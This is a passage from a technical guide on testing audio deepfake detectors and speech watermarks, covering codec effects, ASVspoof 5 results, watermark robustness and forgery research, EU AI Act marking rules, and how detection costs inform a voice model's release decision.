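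Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, used a similar approach to separate a codec's effect on real speech from its effect on fakes. They compared coded real speech with clean fakes, then clean real speech with coded fakes. At low bitrates, the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made real speech look fake, whereas X-Codec mainly made fakes look real. Grouping them in a single "neural codec" row of a results table would hide this difference.

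When Kim and colleagues compressed real and fake speech with DAC to 0.5 kilobits per second, the detector AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of 63%, which is worse than guessing. They then adapted the codec to preserve the evidence that AASIST uses, and the EER fell to 14%. Two other detectors also improved, although the training had not used either one. A bank cannot apply this remedy alone, because calling services would have to adopt the codec.

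### ASVspoof 5 by codec

The ASVspoof 5 organisers put some of the evaluation clips, both real and fake, through codecs, including MP3, several speech codecs and Encodec. They also simulated a mobile call to a landline. Wang and colleagues found that Encodec, with or without MP3, was the hardest condition, followed by the 8 kHz codecs and then the 16 kHz ones.

In the closed condition, the best system on Encodec clips had a minimum cost of 0.35 and the second-best had 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than accepting every clip. In the open condition, the top three systems were all below 0.2, but the median for the better half of the entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for the other codec groups.

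Encodec therefore remained a problem for many of the better open systems. A bank that set its threshold on clean recordings could have a much higher detection cost than these minimums.

### When testers alter only the fakes

Sharma and Wang made ten altered versions of each fake clip in VoxENES 2026 but left the real clips unaltered. These are the EERs, in per cent, for three of their eight detectors. AST had the best overall result.

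| Change to the fakes | AST | RawNet2 | Wav2Vec2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 51.3 | 39.9 |
| AAC compression | 31.8 | 50.2 | 37.9 |
| MP3 compression | 48.4 | 50.1 | 39.8 |
| Strong white noise | 17.4 | 27.9 | 61.2 |
| Weaker white noise | 18.3 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| Background chatter | 25.7 | 33.0 | 45.1 |
| Reduced to 8 kHz and restored | 29.5 | 55.6 | 34.3 |
| Resampled at 16 kHz (control) | 27.1 | 49.7 | 39.7 |
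| Played 10% faster | 26.1 | 53.4 | 37.5 |
| Played 10% slower | 30.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Volume adjusted | 28.5 | 47.1 | 40.1 |

AST and RawNet2 appear to catch fakes better when white noise is added, but only the fakes were noisy. A detector that classified noisy audio as fake would improve in the same way, and would then reject real callers on a noisy street. By contrast, Wav2Vec2-Large rated noisy fakes as more likely to be genuine than clean real speech.

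The MP3 result for AST is ambiguous too. Sharma and Wang suggest that MP3 compression removed fine detail the detector needed, especially at high frequencies. The detector might also have learned to associate MP3 with real speech. Applying the same ten changes to the real clips would help separate these explanations. Resampling, the control, should change almost nothing, but its EERs differ from the unaltered ones by up to 1.6 points, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table mean little.

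### Speech mixed with background sound

A fraudster can add traffic or office sounds, real or generated, to make a call more plausible. Ge and colleagues tested four detectors on mixtures in which the speech and the background could each be real or fake. The EER was 21% to 24% when only the speech was fake and 8% to 13% when only the background was fake.

Detectors did worse on fake speech than on fake background sound, mostly because of one generator, SoulX-Podcast, that was not in the training data. EERs were between 37% and 50% on its speech, compared with 3% to 10% on fake speech from two sources that were in the training data. When the background was fake too, the EERs on SoulX-Podcast fell to between 16% and 20%, probably because the detectors could catch the background instead.

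A red team that adds AI-generated traffic noise to its clones could therefore credit a detector with spotting the cloned voice when it had spotted only the fake traffic noise. Using recorded background sounds avoids this. Training labels also matter. The four detectors had learned to label a mixture fake if either the voice or the background was fake, so a real person speaking over synthetic sound would count as fake.

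### Adversarial attacks

Adversarial attacks alter a clip to make software misjudge it. In ASVspoof 5, some targeted detectors, some targeted verifiers and some targeted both.

In the closed condition, the detection cost of most of the better systems rose substantially when the organisers added a filter aimed at detectors to an existing clone. A filter aimed at verifiers harmed detectors less, and the winning system improved against two attacks that used it. In the task that combined detection with verification, the verifier filter raised the median cost by more than 0.1.

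The gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks was much smaller for systems in the open condition, most of which had pre-trained front ends. Adversarial attacks were still generally harder to detect, but the hardest attack, YourTTS, used no adversarial filter. An ordinary voice clone can therefore be harder for a modern detector to catch than a tampered one.

Tampering can also make a clone sound worse. The filtered DiffVC clones, for example, had low predicted naturalness. Such a clone may be more useful for fooling a bank's software than for fooling a relative. Testers should report results for filtered and unfiltered clones separately, and check whether the filter still works after the audio passes through a phone codec and against detectors that the attackers had no chance to study.

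### When real speech carries a codec's traces

A neural codec in a calling app rebuilds a real person's voice with the same kind of network that many generators use to produce a fake one. Some ASVspoof 5 entrants asked whether speech rebuilt this way should count as spoofed. The organisers count speech as spoofed only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so a real recording passed through Encodec is still bona fide. Wang and colleagues accept that this definition may have to change, and note that neural speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, can leave traces similar to those of a neural codec.

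*AUDDT* found that a common detector labelled 82% of enhanced real speech as fake. The detector was also only 2% accurate on WaveFake, a collection of real speech rebuilt by vocoders, because *AUDDT* counted the rebuilt clips as real. Many other researchers label such clips as fake, which would make the same detector about 98% accurate.

Developers may label rebuilt speech as fake because it is an easily made substitute for the output of codec-based generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) shows how this can make detection less accurate. The researchers passed the real and fake clips in three collections through seven neural codecs. The results below are EERs in per cent. XLS-R-2B had been trained on rebuilt speech labelled as fake, XLS-R-SLS had not, and PCL-NET is the researchers' own detector, trained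 to give similar results before and after neural coding.

| Detector | Fakes from codec-based generators | In-the-Wild, original | In-the-Wild, neurally coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | 24.3 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| XLS-R-2B | 3.7 | 1.3 | 27.8 |
| PCL-NET | 31.3 | 18.0 | 23.4 |

XLS-R-2B is excellent at detecting codec-based fakes but loses its advantage when a neural codec has processed all the clips. PCL-NET performs slightly better after neural coding but much worse on everything else in the table. PCL-NET did better on another collection, Fake-or-Real, where its EER after neural coding was 9.8%, compared with 51.2% for XLS-R-2B. Abdullah and colleagues believe that detectors like XLS-R-2B reject real speech, which is plausible, but they report only EERs, which don't measure how often this happens.

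*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) tests how detection changes when real speech passed through a neural codec is labelled as real or fake during training. The detector's EER against codec-based fakes was 10.7% when the real speech was uncoded and 22.1% when it was neurally coded. Training with EnCodec-coded real speech labelled as real reduced the EER on such speech from 24.5% to 6.6%. Labelling it as fake raised the EER to 36.8% and did not make codec-based fakes easier to detect overall.

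The label "real" can also increase detection errors. For Mimi, a codec aimed more at speech generation, it raised the EER from 7.5% to 14.3% on clones from a generator that uses Mimi. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the right label depends on what the codec was designed for, and warn against labelling speech from compression codecs "fake".

For fraud testing, a workable definition is that speech is genuine if the person spoke those words in that voice. Speech is still genuine after coding or noise reduction, but not after voice conversion. Some cases remain hard, such as a customer who has lost their voice and calls the bank with a synthetic copy of it, because the speech is spoofed even though the customer is not a fraudster.

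A company that gives detector developers samples from a new model before release should include real speech that has been through the model's codec, labelled as real. If the developers receive only clones, their detectors may learn to recognise the codec rather than cloned speech.

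## Testing the watermark

A watermark is a signal that the company deliberately adds to generated speech. It should be easier to find than the accidental traces that spoofing detectors rely on, because the company chooses both the signal and the program that searches for it. Testers still need to find out how often the program mistakenly detects a watermark in ordinary speech, what kinds of processing destroy the watermark, whether anyone else can forge it, and whether listeners can hear it.

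### How AudioSeal works

Most studies of speech watermarks compare them with AudioSeal, a system from Meta. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two neural networks. The embedder takes a finished recording and produces a much quieter waveform of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked recording. The watermark detector takes any recording and estimates the probability that the mark is present at each of the 16,000 values in a second of sound.

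San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together on one-second clips, repeating these steps:

1. The embedder creates a mark and adds it to the clip.
2. The training program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. In most of them it restores the original speech or substitutes silence or another clip, so that the detector learns where a mark starts and stops.
3. The program distorts the clip, for example with a filter, noise, an echo or MP3 compression. It chooses a distortion more often if the detector handles it badly.
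4. The detector examines marked and unmarked speech, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce their combined loss, a number that measures how badly they are doing.

Part of the loss measures detection. If the detector assigns a marked value a probability p of being marked, the loss is −ln p. This is about 0.11 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) and 2.3 for a confident wrong one (p = 0.1). For an unmarked value the loss is −ln(1 − p), which penalises false positives in the same way.

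Other parts of the loss keep the mark inaudible. The most distinctive uses auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one at the same time and in the same frequency range. The program divides the speech and the mark into short windows and frequency bands, and calculates for each one

difference = loudness of the mark − loudness of the speech.

The training loss gives the most weight to the largest differences because a listener is most likely to notice the mark there. The embedder therefore learns to put more of the mark under loud speech and less in the pauses. A stronger mark is easier to recover but also easier to hear, so training has to balance the two.

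The mark can also carry a 16-bit message, which might identify the version of the model. The detector decides whether a whole clip is marked by averaging its probabilities and comparing the result with a threshold, normally 0.5. It can also locate a marked passage within a longer recording. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the detector located that second almost exactly. This would help when someone has replaced a few words in a genuine recording.

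In tests by its designers, San Roman and colleagues, AudioSeal's detection accuracy was close to perfect after most kinds of editing. It was 98% after the neural codec EnCodec but only 61% after a strong filter that removed low frequencies. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the designers chose the best threshold for each kind of editing, knowing which clips were watermarked.

### Marks made during generation

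AudioSeal works on speech from any generator because it adds the watermark after the speech is generated. Other designs embed the watermark in choices that the generator makes anyway.

*DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) encodes a watermark, a secret sequence of 0s and 1s, in the syllable lengths of speech from a Mandarin text-to-speech system. The system first predicts how many short frames each syllable will last. An even number stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. If the sequence requires a 0 and the system predicts nine frames, DuraMark changes the length to eight or ten, whichever the system assigns the higher probability. The system then generates the speech with the new length.

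To detect the watermark, a second network estimates the length d of each syllable and converts it to −cos(πd), which is −1 when d is even and 1 when d is odd. The program multiplies each value by −1 or 1, according to the secret sequence, and averages the results over all the syllables. Perfectly marked speech scores 1, while unmarked speech should score near 0 because its matches and mismatches roughly cancel out.

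*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) presents Redwing, a watermark that uses a secret key to slightly change the odds with which a speech model picks its codec tokens. The detector has to turn the received sound back into tokens, and some come out different even if nobody has touched the recording. Lee and colleagues counted which tokens replace each other in 20 hours of speech and gave those tokens similar values in the watermark, so that a substitution changes the evidence only slightly.

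*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It encodes finished speech as tokens, spreads a 16-bit message over all eight layers of tokens, and decodes the tokens back into speech. This puts the mark in the part of the signal that a neural codec tries to preserve, but passing the speech through a codec to add the mark lowers the sound quality.

All these methods have a weakness when a company publishes its model, because a person who runs the code can leave out a separate marking step. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, therefore put the mark into the weights of the network that produces the waveform. They train a small add-on and merge it into the original weights W₀:

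W = W₀ + BSA

A and B are matrices learned in training, and S encodes the message. The company can change the message before release without retraining the add-on. Once the add-on is merged into the network, the network watermarks everything it produces, and there is no separate watermarking step to skip.

In its designers' tests, P2Mark survived common edits about as well as AudioSeal. After a filter removed everything above 500 Hz, which makes speech very muffled, P2Mark recovered half the bits correctly, the same as guessing would, and AudioSeal and WavMark, an earlier watermark from Microsoft, did no better. More importantly, Ren and colleagues designed P2Mark for models whose weights are public but did not test deliberate attacks by someone who has the weights.

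### False positives on ordinary speech

Testers should start by measuring how often the detector flags unwatermarked recordings of real people. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that checks a billion clips a day. A false positive rate of one in a thousand would leave it with a million wrongly flagged clips to review daily. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million unwatermarked clips with no false positives.

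Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on how these rates change. They set each watermark detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of unmarked answers from Moshi, a conversational speech model. They then kept that threshold for 1,000 recordings of human speakers. AudioSeal's results were much worse than the threshold implied:

| Human recordings without a watermark | Flagged by AudioSeal |
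|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.3% |
| After eight passes through Opus, an ordinary internet codec | 7.0% |
| After eight passes through Mimi, a neural codec | 42.2% |
| After eight passes through EnCodec | 79.1% |

WavMark and two other added watermarks flagged at most 1.6% under the same conditions, and Redwing at most 0.8%. A normal recording would go through far fewer than eight passes, but the first row involves no processing. A threshold that works on unmarked synthetic speech may be wrong for human speech, so testers should set it using the kind of recordings that people will submit. AudioSeal's default threshold might also give different rates from the one Lee and colleagues set.

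False positives can make a damaged watermark appear to survive. AudioSeal still flagged 82% of Moshi's marked answers after eight passes through EnCodec, but it also flagged 75% of the unmarked ones. Testers therefore need to process marked and unmarked speech in the same way, as with spoofing detectors.

Unmarked speech can also match a customer's message by chance. Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 customers a different 16-bit message and searches a recording for all of them. There are 65,536 possible messages, so if unmarked speech produced random bits, it would exactly match one of the customers' messages about 1.5% of the time (1,000 ÷ 65,536). Allowing for a few damaged bits would raise that rate considerably.

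AudioSeal reduces this risk by checking whether a clip is watermarked before reading the message. But when San Roman and colleagues tested it on edited clips with 10,000 possible messages, it identified the right message in only 56% of cases. It matched about 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong message. That might be enough to start an investigation, but it is poor evidence for accusing a particular customer.

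### Detection after ordinary handling

The next test is whether the watermark can still be detected after ordinary handling of the clip, with no attempt to hide its origin. Testers can reuse the conditions from their tests of spoofing detectors, such as phone calls, MP3 compression and loudspeaker playback.

Watermarks generally survive conventional compression. In *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and three other designs on 200 five-second clips. They measured how many marked clips each design detected when it also flagged 1% of unmarked clips. Four of the five detected every marked clip after MP3 or Opus compression. The fifth, Collaborative, detected 64% after MP3 and 79% after Opus, and none after a filter removed all sound above 4,000 Hz. A landline call removes slightly more, so Collaborative would probably be useless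 for detecting landline fraud.

Room echo matters when someone plays a clone through a loudspeaker. AudioSeal detected 96% of clips with simulated echo in the test by O'Reilly and colleagues, and 82% in a later test (Juvela, 2026, *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*). All of these results come from software simulations, so a company concerned about phone fraud should also send marked clips through real calls.

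Marks made during generation have different weaknesses from added watermarks. Redwing's detector has to line up its secret key with the frames of the recording, and it loses most of the mark if someone cuts off the beginning or changes the speed. A user who trims a voicemail before posting it could accidentally destroy the evidence. Trimming did not affect AudioSeal or the other added watermarks that Lee and colleagues tested. They suggest using both types together but have not tested whether the two marks interfere with each other.

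Watermarks are also harder to detect in short recordings. Redwing detected 95% of Moshi's untouched answers, and 29 of its 31 misses were answers of four seconds or less. When DuraMark had to transcribe the speech itself, it detected 99% of passages of 33 to 64 syllables and 94% of those of 17 to 32. In a family emergency scam, the cloned voice may say fewer than ten words. Testers should use clips of that length, because results from ten-second clips could greatly overstate how often the watermark would be detected in such a call.

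### Processing that the designers did not train for

Neural codecs are a harder test than MP3 because they rebuild the sound from a compact description, which may leave out a quiet added signal. O'Reilly and colleagues found that none of the watermarks they compared survived every kind of processing. Several neural codecs designed for speech reduced detection to a few per cent for every watermark except Collaborative, which was detected in between 2% and 44% of clips. These figures are favourable to the watermarks because O'Reilly and colleagues chose a new detection threshold for each kind of processing.

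Juvela compared AudioSeal and WavMark with a new watermark, whose training included the neural codecs Mimi and SNAC. These are the percentages of marked clips that each one detected at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| DAC | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| EnCodec, 12 kilobits per second | 99.2 | 2.5 | 97.9 |
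| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2 | 2.2 | 62.6 |
| NanoCodec | 0.9 | 0.4 | 77.2 |
| Mimi | 1.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 |
| SNAC | 1.0 | 1.1 | 80.0 |

A detection rate of about 1% means the watermark is effectively gone, since unmarked clips are flagged at the same rate. AudioSeal and WavMark survived DAC but failed under SpeechTokenizer, NanoCodec, Mimi and SNAC. Juvela's watermark was much more resilient to codecs, but it was detected in only 25% of clips with room echo.

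Juvela's result for WavMark under DAC conflicts with that of O'Reilly and colleagues, who found that WavMark detected nothing after DAC. The codec version may explain the difference, since Juvela used 24 kHz DAC and O'Reilly and colleagues apparently used the 44.1 kHz version. In Wu and colleagues' NeuMark study, WavMark recovered 91% of its message bits after 24 kHz DAC but only 50%, the rate for guessing, after 16 kHz DAC. Juvela also assumed that the start of each one-second mark was known, which made detection easier. A report that a watermark "survives DAC" therefore needs to include the codec version, bitrate and scoring method.

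Juvela trained otherwise identical watermarks with different codecs and found that the choice of codec had a large effect. The watermark trained with EnCodec was detected in 99.7% of clips after EnCodec, but in only 6.8% after DAC and 21% with no codec applied. Watermarks trained with Mimi or SNAC held up much better under other codecs, perhaps because these two compress speech so heavily that the mark has to become part of the speech's main features. But the watermark trained only with Mimi was detected in just 2.3% of clips after SNAC.

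The watermarks placed deeper in the speech did better in their designers' tests. DuraMark detected more than 95% of clips after every neural codec and vocoder that Mou and colleagues tried. For example, it detected 97% after SpeechTokenizer, compared with 0.4% for AudioSeal. Redwing detected 81% of Moshi's answers after eight passes through Mimi, while a simpler watermark of the same type detected 8%.

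NeuMark's training used EnCodec but not two other neural codecs, DAC and WavTokenizer. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the better of NeuMark's two versions scored 0.98 and 1.00 on speech processed with two versions of DAC, but 0.50 on speech processed with WavTokenizer. WavTokenizer represents speech with a single layer of tokens, so it probably couldn't preserve a message that NeuMark had spread over eight layers.

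Designers choose which kinds of processing to test, and they may overlook their own system's weaknesses. AudioSeal's designers tested it on EnCodec, which they had prepared it for, and independent researchers later found codecs that defeat it. Mou and colleagues did not test DuraMark on sped-up or slowed-down audio, although a change of speed alters the length of every syllable. DuraMark, Redwing and NeuMark are promising, but it will not be clear whether they are dependable until other researchers have tried to break them.

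*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that software for cleaning up speech, and not just codecs, can make neural watermarks undetectable. A company's red team should test the watermark against processing that its designers did not choose, and the designers should not learn what that processing is until the watermark is final.

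### Forged marks

A robust watermark survives processing that isn't meant to damage it, but it may still not be secure, meaning able to resist someone who wants to remove or fake it. In *Yours or Mine?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three systems, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, and found that a forged mark replaced the genuine one almost every time.

A forged watermark could make a real recording look artificial. A politician's opponents might add an AI company's mark to a genuine speech to discredit it, or a fraudster might flood the company with false reports. A mark is therefore evidence, but not proof, of where a clip came from. A company that keeps records of what its model generated can look for a matching request. If it finds none, the mark may be forged or the detection may be a false positive.

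San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping the watermark detector's weights secret, because an attacker who had them could remove the mark with little loss of sound quality. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims. A reasonable compromise is to let people submit a limited number of recordings for checking without giving them the detector. Testers should try forgery both with the access a member of the public would have and with the access an employee might leak. Their public report can give the success rates without the methods.

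### How a watermark can mislead a spoofing detector

A forged mark may also affect detectors that were never meant to look for watermarks. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two copies of the detector AASIST on the ASVspoof 2019 data. For one copy, they added PerTh, Resemble AI's watermark, to every fake in the training set but not to the real speech. That copy largely learned to find PerTh, and its EER was 0.7% on marked fakes but 31.2% on the same fakes without the mark. When they added PerTh to real speech, this copy rejected 58% of it, while the copy trained on unmarked data rejected 0.3%.

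A commercial detector had a milder form of the same problem. It rejected 4 of 100 genuine English clips without PerTh and 13 of the same clips with it. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of speech from generators that add PerTh by default. When the watermark was removed from fakes, the detector still caught nearly all of them from other traces.

Müller and Debus fixed their own detector by training it on marked and unmarked versions of both real and fake speech. Its EER on unmarked fakes fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the copy trained without watermarks. Müller also works for Resemble AI, but the finding reflects poorly on the company's own watermark. *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025) had earlier identified watermarks as an overlooked cause of errors in spoofing detectors, and it describes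 watermarks absent from the training data as an unsolved problem.

A company that sends samples of a new model to detector developers should include clones with and without its watermark, as well as watermarked real speech. Testers should evaluate the spoofing detectors on all three. If they tested only watermarked clones, they might conclude that a detector recognised the new generator when it had recognised only the watermark.

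### What listeners can hear

The published watermarks do little audible damage. On a 100-point scale, listeners gave speech marked with AudioSeal an average of 77, with a margin of error of about six points, and the unmarked originals 80. Eleven listeners rated DuraMark's speech 4.04 out of 5 and the same system's unmarked speech 4.05. In Juvela's test, 26 people compared marked recordings with the originals and had no clear preference.

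Small listening panels can miss a fault that affects only certain voices or sounds. Testers should include quiet speech, long pauses and a range of speakers, and have people compare marked and unmarked clips without knowing which is which. Customers who narrate audiobooks will listen over headphones for hours and may notice something that a crowd worker misses when listening for only five seconds.

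For a watermark that works through a codec, testers need three versions of each clip: the original, the original after the codec, and the marked clip. Wu and colleagues compared all three for TraceableSpeech, an earlier watermark of this kind. Its marked speech had a predicted quality score of 2.5 against the original and 4.2 against unmarked speech from the same codec, so the codec had caused most of the damage. This distinction helps engineers improve the watermark, but customers hear the combined damage from the codec and the watermark.

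### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Like spoofing detectors, watermark detectors tend to fail on processing that was absent from their training. More varied training helps but does not make them reliable under every new codec. A watermark detector finds only speech from generators whose owners have agreed to mark it, whereas a spoofing detector has a chance of catching speech from an unknown generator.

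If half of all fraudulent clips come from generators that add a watermark, and the watermark survives in 90% of those clips, a perfect watermark detector would find 45% of the fraud. The other 55% would have no detectable watermark, like real speech, so a bank could not treat a missing watermark as a sign that a caller is genuine.

Searching for every mark also produces more false positives. If a bank ran ten companies' watermark detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, it would flag nearly 10% of its genuine callers (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The companies would need either much lower error rates or a shared watermark, which would give forgers a single target.

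Several large providers watermark their audio. OpenAI has described watermarking the output of Voice Engine. Zhong and colleagues report that Resemble AI's Chatterbox adds the PerTh watermark by default, and that the watermark was still detectable in 60% of clips after one pass through EnCodec. Müller and Debus list ElevenLabs among the commercial platforms that use watermarks, and report that Meta used AudioSeal in its public audio demonstrations. A buyer should ask each provider which products and account types add the watermark, whether customers can switch it off, and who can check a recording for it.

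### Signed metadata and the European rules

A company can also record a clip's origin in signed metadata. The file then includes a short statement with details such as the generator's name and the date, and a digital signature that the company creates with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the statement or the sound. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so signed metadata protects against forgery much better than the watermarks that Yao and colleagues tested.

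Signed metadata is separate from the sound, so converting the file may delete it, and a phone call transmits none of it. It therefore suits a downloaded audiobook or a clip on a news site, while a watermark has some chance of reaching the person who answers a fraudulent call.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply audio generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. The marking method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, but open-source generators are not. The article also requires anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions.

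The voluntary Code of Practice of June 2026 sets out how companies can meet these duties. It calls for layered marking, which for audio files means signed metadata plus an inaudible watermark, so that one may remain if the other fails. Testers should measure each layer separately and then both together. Only the watermark can survive a phone line, so good results on downloaded files are weak evidence that the marking will work on calls.

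The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 50 starts to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market by that date until February 2, 2027 to comply with the marking rule, and the European Parliament and the Council then negotiated the length of that delay. The final amended law, rather than the proposal, determines the deadline for these older generators. The Act sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate for audio, so it doesn't settle whether a particular watermark is good enough.

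## From test scores to a release decision

By this stage the testers have measured how often clones pass a verifier, how many get past the consent check, what share each detector accepts, and how often the watermark survives a phone call. The company has to use these results to decide who may use the model. The detector results are the easiest to misread, because most researchers report them as equal error rates (EERs), and a detector with a low EER can still be useless in practice.

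### Putting a price on each error

The EER alone isn't enough to make a release decision, because setting its threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake. It also treats both types of error as equally bad, but for a bank, doubting an honest customer costs far less than paying a fraudster.

The detection cost function (DCF) puts a price on each error. Suppose that rejecting a real caller costs R, accepting a fake costs A, and a share π of the calls are fake. The average cost per call is then

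R × (1 − π) × false rejection rate + A × π × false acceptance rate.

Dividing by A × π puts the cost on a more convenient scale:

DCF = β × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate, where β = (R ÷ A) × (1 − π) ÷ π.

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues set R at 1, A at 10 and π at 5%, which gives the weight of 1.90 in the earlier ranking formula. A detector that accepts everything has a DCF of 1, and one that rejects everything has a DCF of 1.90.

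The assumed share of fakes affects β as much as the costs do. If only one in 10,000 of a phone company's calls were fake and the costs stayed the same, β would be about 1,000, and false rejections would dominate the result. The detector that scored best at β = 1.90 might then not be the best choice for the company.

The DCF also depends on the threshold. The minimum cost, which decided the ASVspoof 5 ranking, is the lowest that any threshold could give. The actual cost is the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. It can't be lower than the minimum, and a large gap between the two means the detector is badly calibrated.

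To fix the threshold in advance, the organisers treated each score as a log-likelihood ratio:

score = ln(probability of this evidence if the clip is real ÷ probability of it if the clip is fake).

The policy that minimizes expected loss is then to accept every clip that scores above −ln β. For β = 1.90 this threshold is −0.64, so the detector should accept a clip unless the evidence fits a fake at least 1.9 times as well as it fits real speech. If β were 1,000, the threshold would be −6.9, and the detector should reject a clip only if the evidence fit a fake at least 1,000 times as well.

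### A winner that accepted everything

Team T45 won the open condition of ASVspoof 5 with the lowest minimum cost, so its system separated real from fake better than any other. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, probably because they were probabilities. The preset threshold of −0.64 was below all of them, so the system accepted every clip, and its actual cost was 1.90 × 0 + 1 = 1, the same as having no detector.

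T45's system would not necessarily have done better under a different assumption about the share of fakes. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the threshold for shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, it accepted everything or rejected everything over much of the range. T27's system had a slightly higher minimum cost, but its cost stayed low across the same range. It also scored 0.2 on a measure that penalises confident scores for the wrong answer, where 0 is perfect and a detector that gave every clip a neutral score of 0 would get 1.

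The repair for T45 was to replace each original score y with ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.1 into −2.2. The preset threshold of −0.64 now corresponds to an original score of about 0.34, which is inside the range that the system uses. T45's costs fell sharply, almost to those of an ideally calibrated version. The clips stayed in the same order, so the EER and the minimum cost did not change.

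This formula works only for scores that are probabilities. T27 used a more general method, logistic regression, which can learn from labelled clips how to scale and shift a detector's scores. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor separation. A tester who saw only T45's actual cost might have rejected the best detector in the contest.

The repair may not hold on other recordings, however. Wang and colleagues compared the two systems on ASVspoof 5's own evaluation data, and a threshold that suits one set of recordings can fail on another, as the Whisper detector's did in Romanian. Testers should therefore calibrate each detector on recordings like those it will meet, such as real customers' phone calls, and check it on different calls. Reporting both costs for each condition shows whether a bad result calls for a new threshold or a new detector.

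### When almost every caller is real

Good calibration does not prevent the flood of false alarms in the earlier example of a phone company that screens 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them cloned. That example assumed error rates of 2%. T27's system had an EER of 3.3% on a sample of ASVspoof 5 and about 13% on In-the-Wild, and at those rates the company would get these results:

| | 3.3% of each error | 13% of each error |
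|---|---|---|
| Cloned calls flagged | 97 | 87 |
| Real calls flagged | about 33,000 | about 130,000 |
| Flags that are correct | about 1 in 340 | about 1 in 1,500 |

The detector in the first column catches nearly every clone, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Flagging calls at this rate is worthwhile only if catching one clone outweighs the trouble of about 340 false flags. With ASVspoof 5's costs, the DCF would be about 33, which is 33 times what it would be with the detector switched off.

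The response to a flag therefore has to be cheap. If each flag triggers a $5 security check, the bank spends about $1,700 checking honest callers for every clone it catches, which it might accept for large transfers. If each flag instead blocks the call, at a cost of $50 in complaints and lost business, the bank loses about $17,000 for every clone it catches. At these error rates, it is hard to justify blocking calls automatically on a detector's score alone, particularly as the blocked callers may include people in real emergencies.

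False warnings do less harm, but someone who takes five calls a day would get about 60 of them a year and would receive a cloned call about once every five and a half years. Human review takes staff time. At five minutes per flag, the 33,000 flagged calls would take about 2,750 hours. Having reviewers listen again would not help much, since people often mistake clones for real voices. Calling the customer back on a known number would give reviewers much better evidence.

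Using the detector only where fraud is more likely is more promising. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million calls the caller asks to send money to a new account, and that these include 90 of the 100 cloned calls. The same detector would flag 87 of the cloned calls and about 330 real ones, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. The bank could realistically call all of these customers back. It would still miss the three cloned calls that the detector didn't flag and the ten in which the caller asked for something else.

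The same detector is even more useful to a journalist with a suspicious recording of a politician. If half of such recordings are fake, about 97% of its flags will be correct, provided its error rate holds for recordings of that kind. A company that publishes detection results for its voice model should therefore give the error rates, so that users can work out how reliable the detector's flags are for their own mix of real and fake recordings.

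### The release options

A company can release a voice model in four main ways, which differ most in what it can do once something goes wrong:

| Release | Who can clone a voice | Remedy after misuse | Results that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset voices | Nobody, if the controls work | Change or withdraw the service | How often the model strays from its presets |
| Vetted access | Customers whom staff have approved | Close the account and consult its records | Checks on applicants and on consent |
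| Open service | Anyone who signs up | The same, though the customer may have lied about who they are | How many clones the consent check accepts |
| Public weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Almost none | Imitation and detectability, including altered versions |

The company should check which safeguards would still work in each fraud scenario rather than average the results into one safety score, because a strength in one test may do nothing about a weakness in another. A watermark that survives MP3 compression in every test is little use if fraudsters use the model for phone calls. In a family emergency call made with an open service, the consent check might be almost the only safeguard, because the clip may be too short for the watermark and the parent's phone probably has no detector. If the consent check accepts 40% of clones, as in the invented results given earlier, the company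 should fix it or vet its customers before release.

Some releases fit more than one row of the table. According to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026), Google's model offers more than 2,000 ready-made voices and also clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. Its users therefore need results for both the ready-made voices and the cloning.

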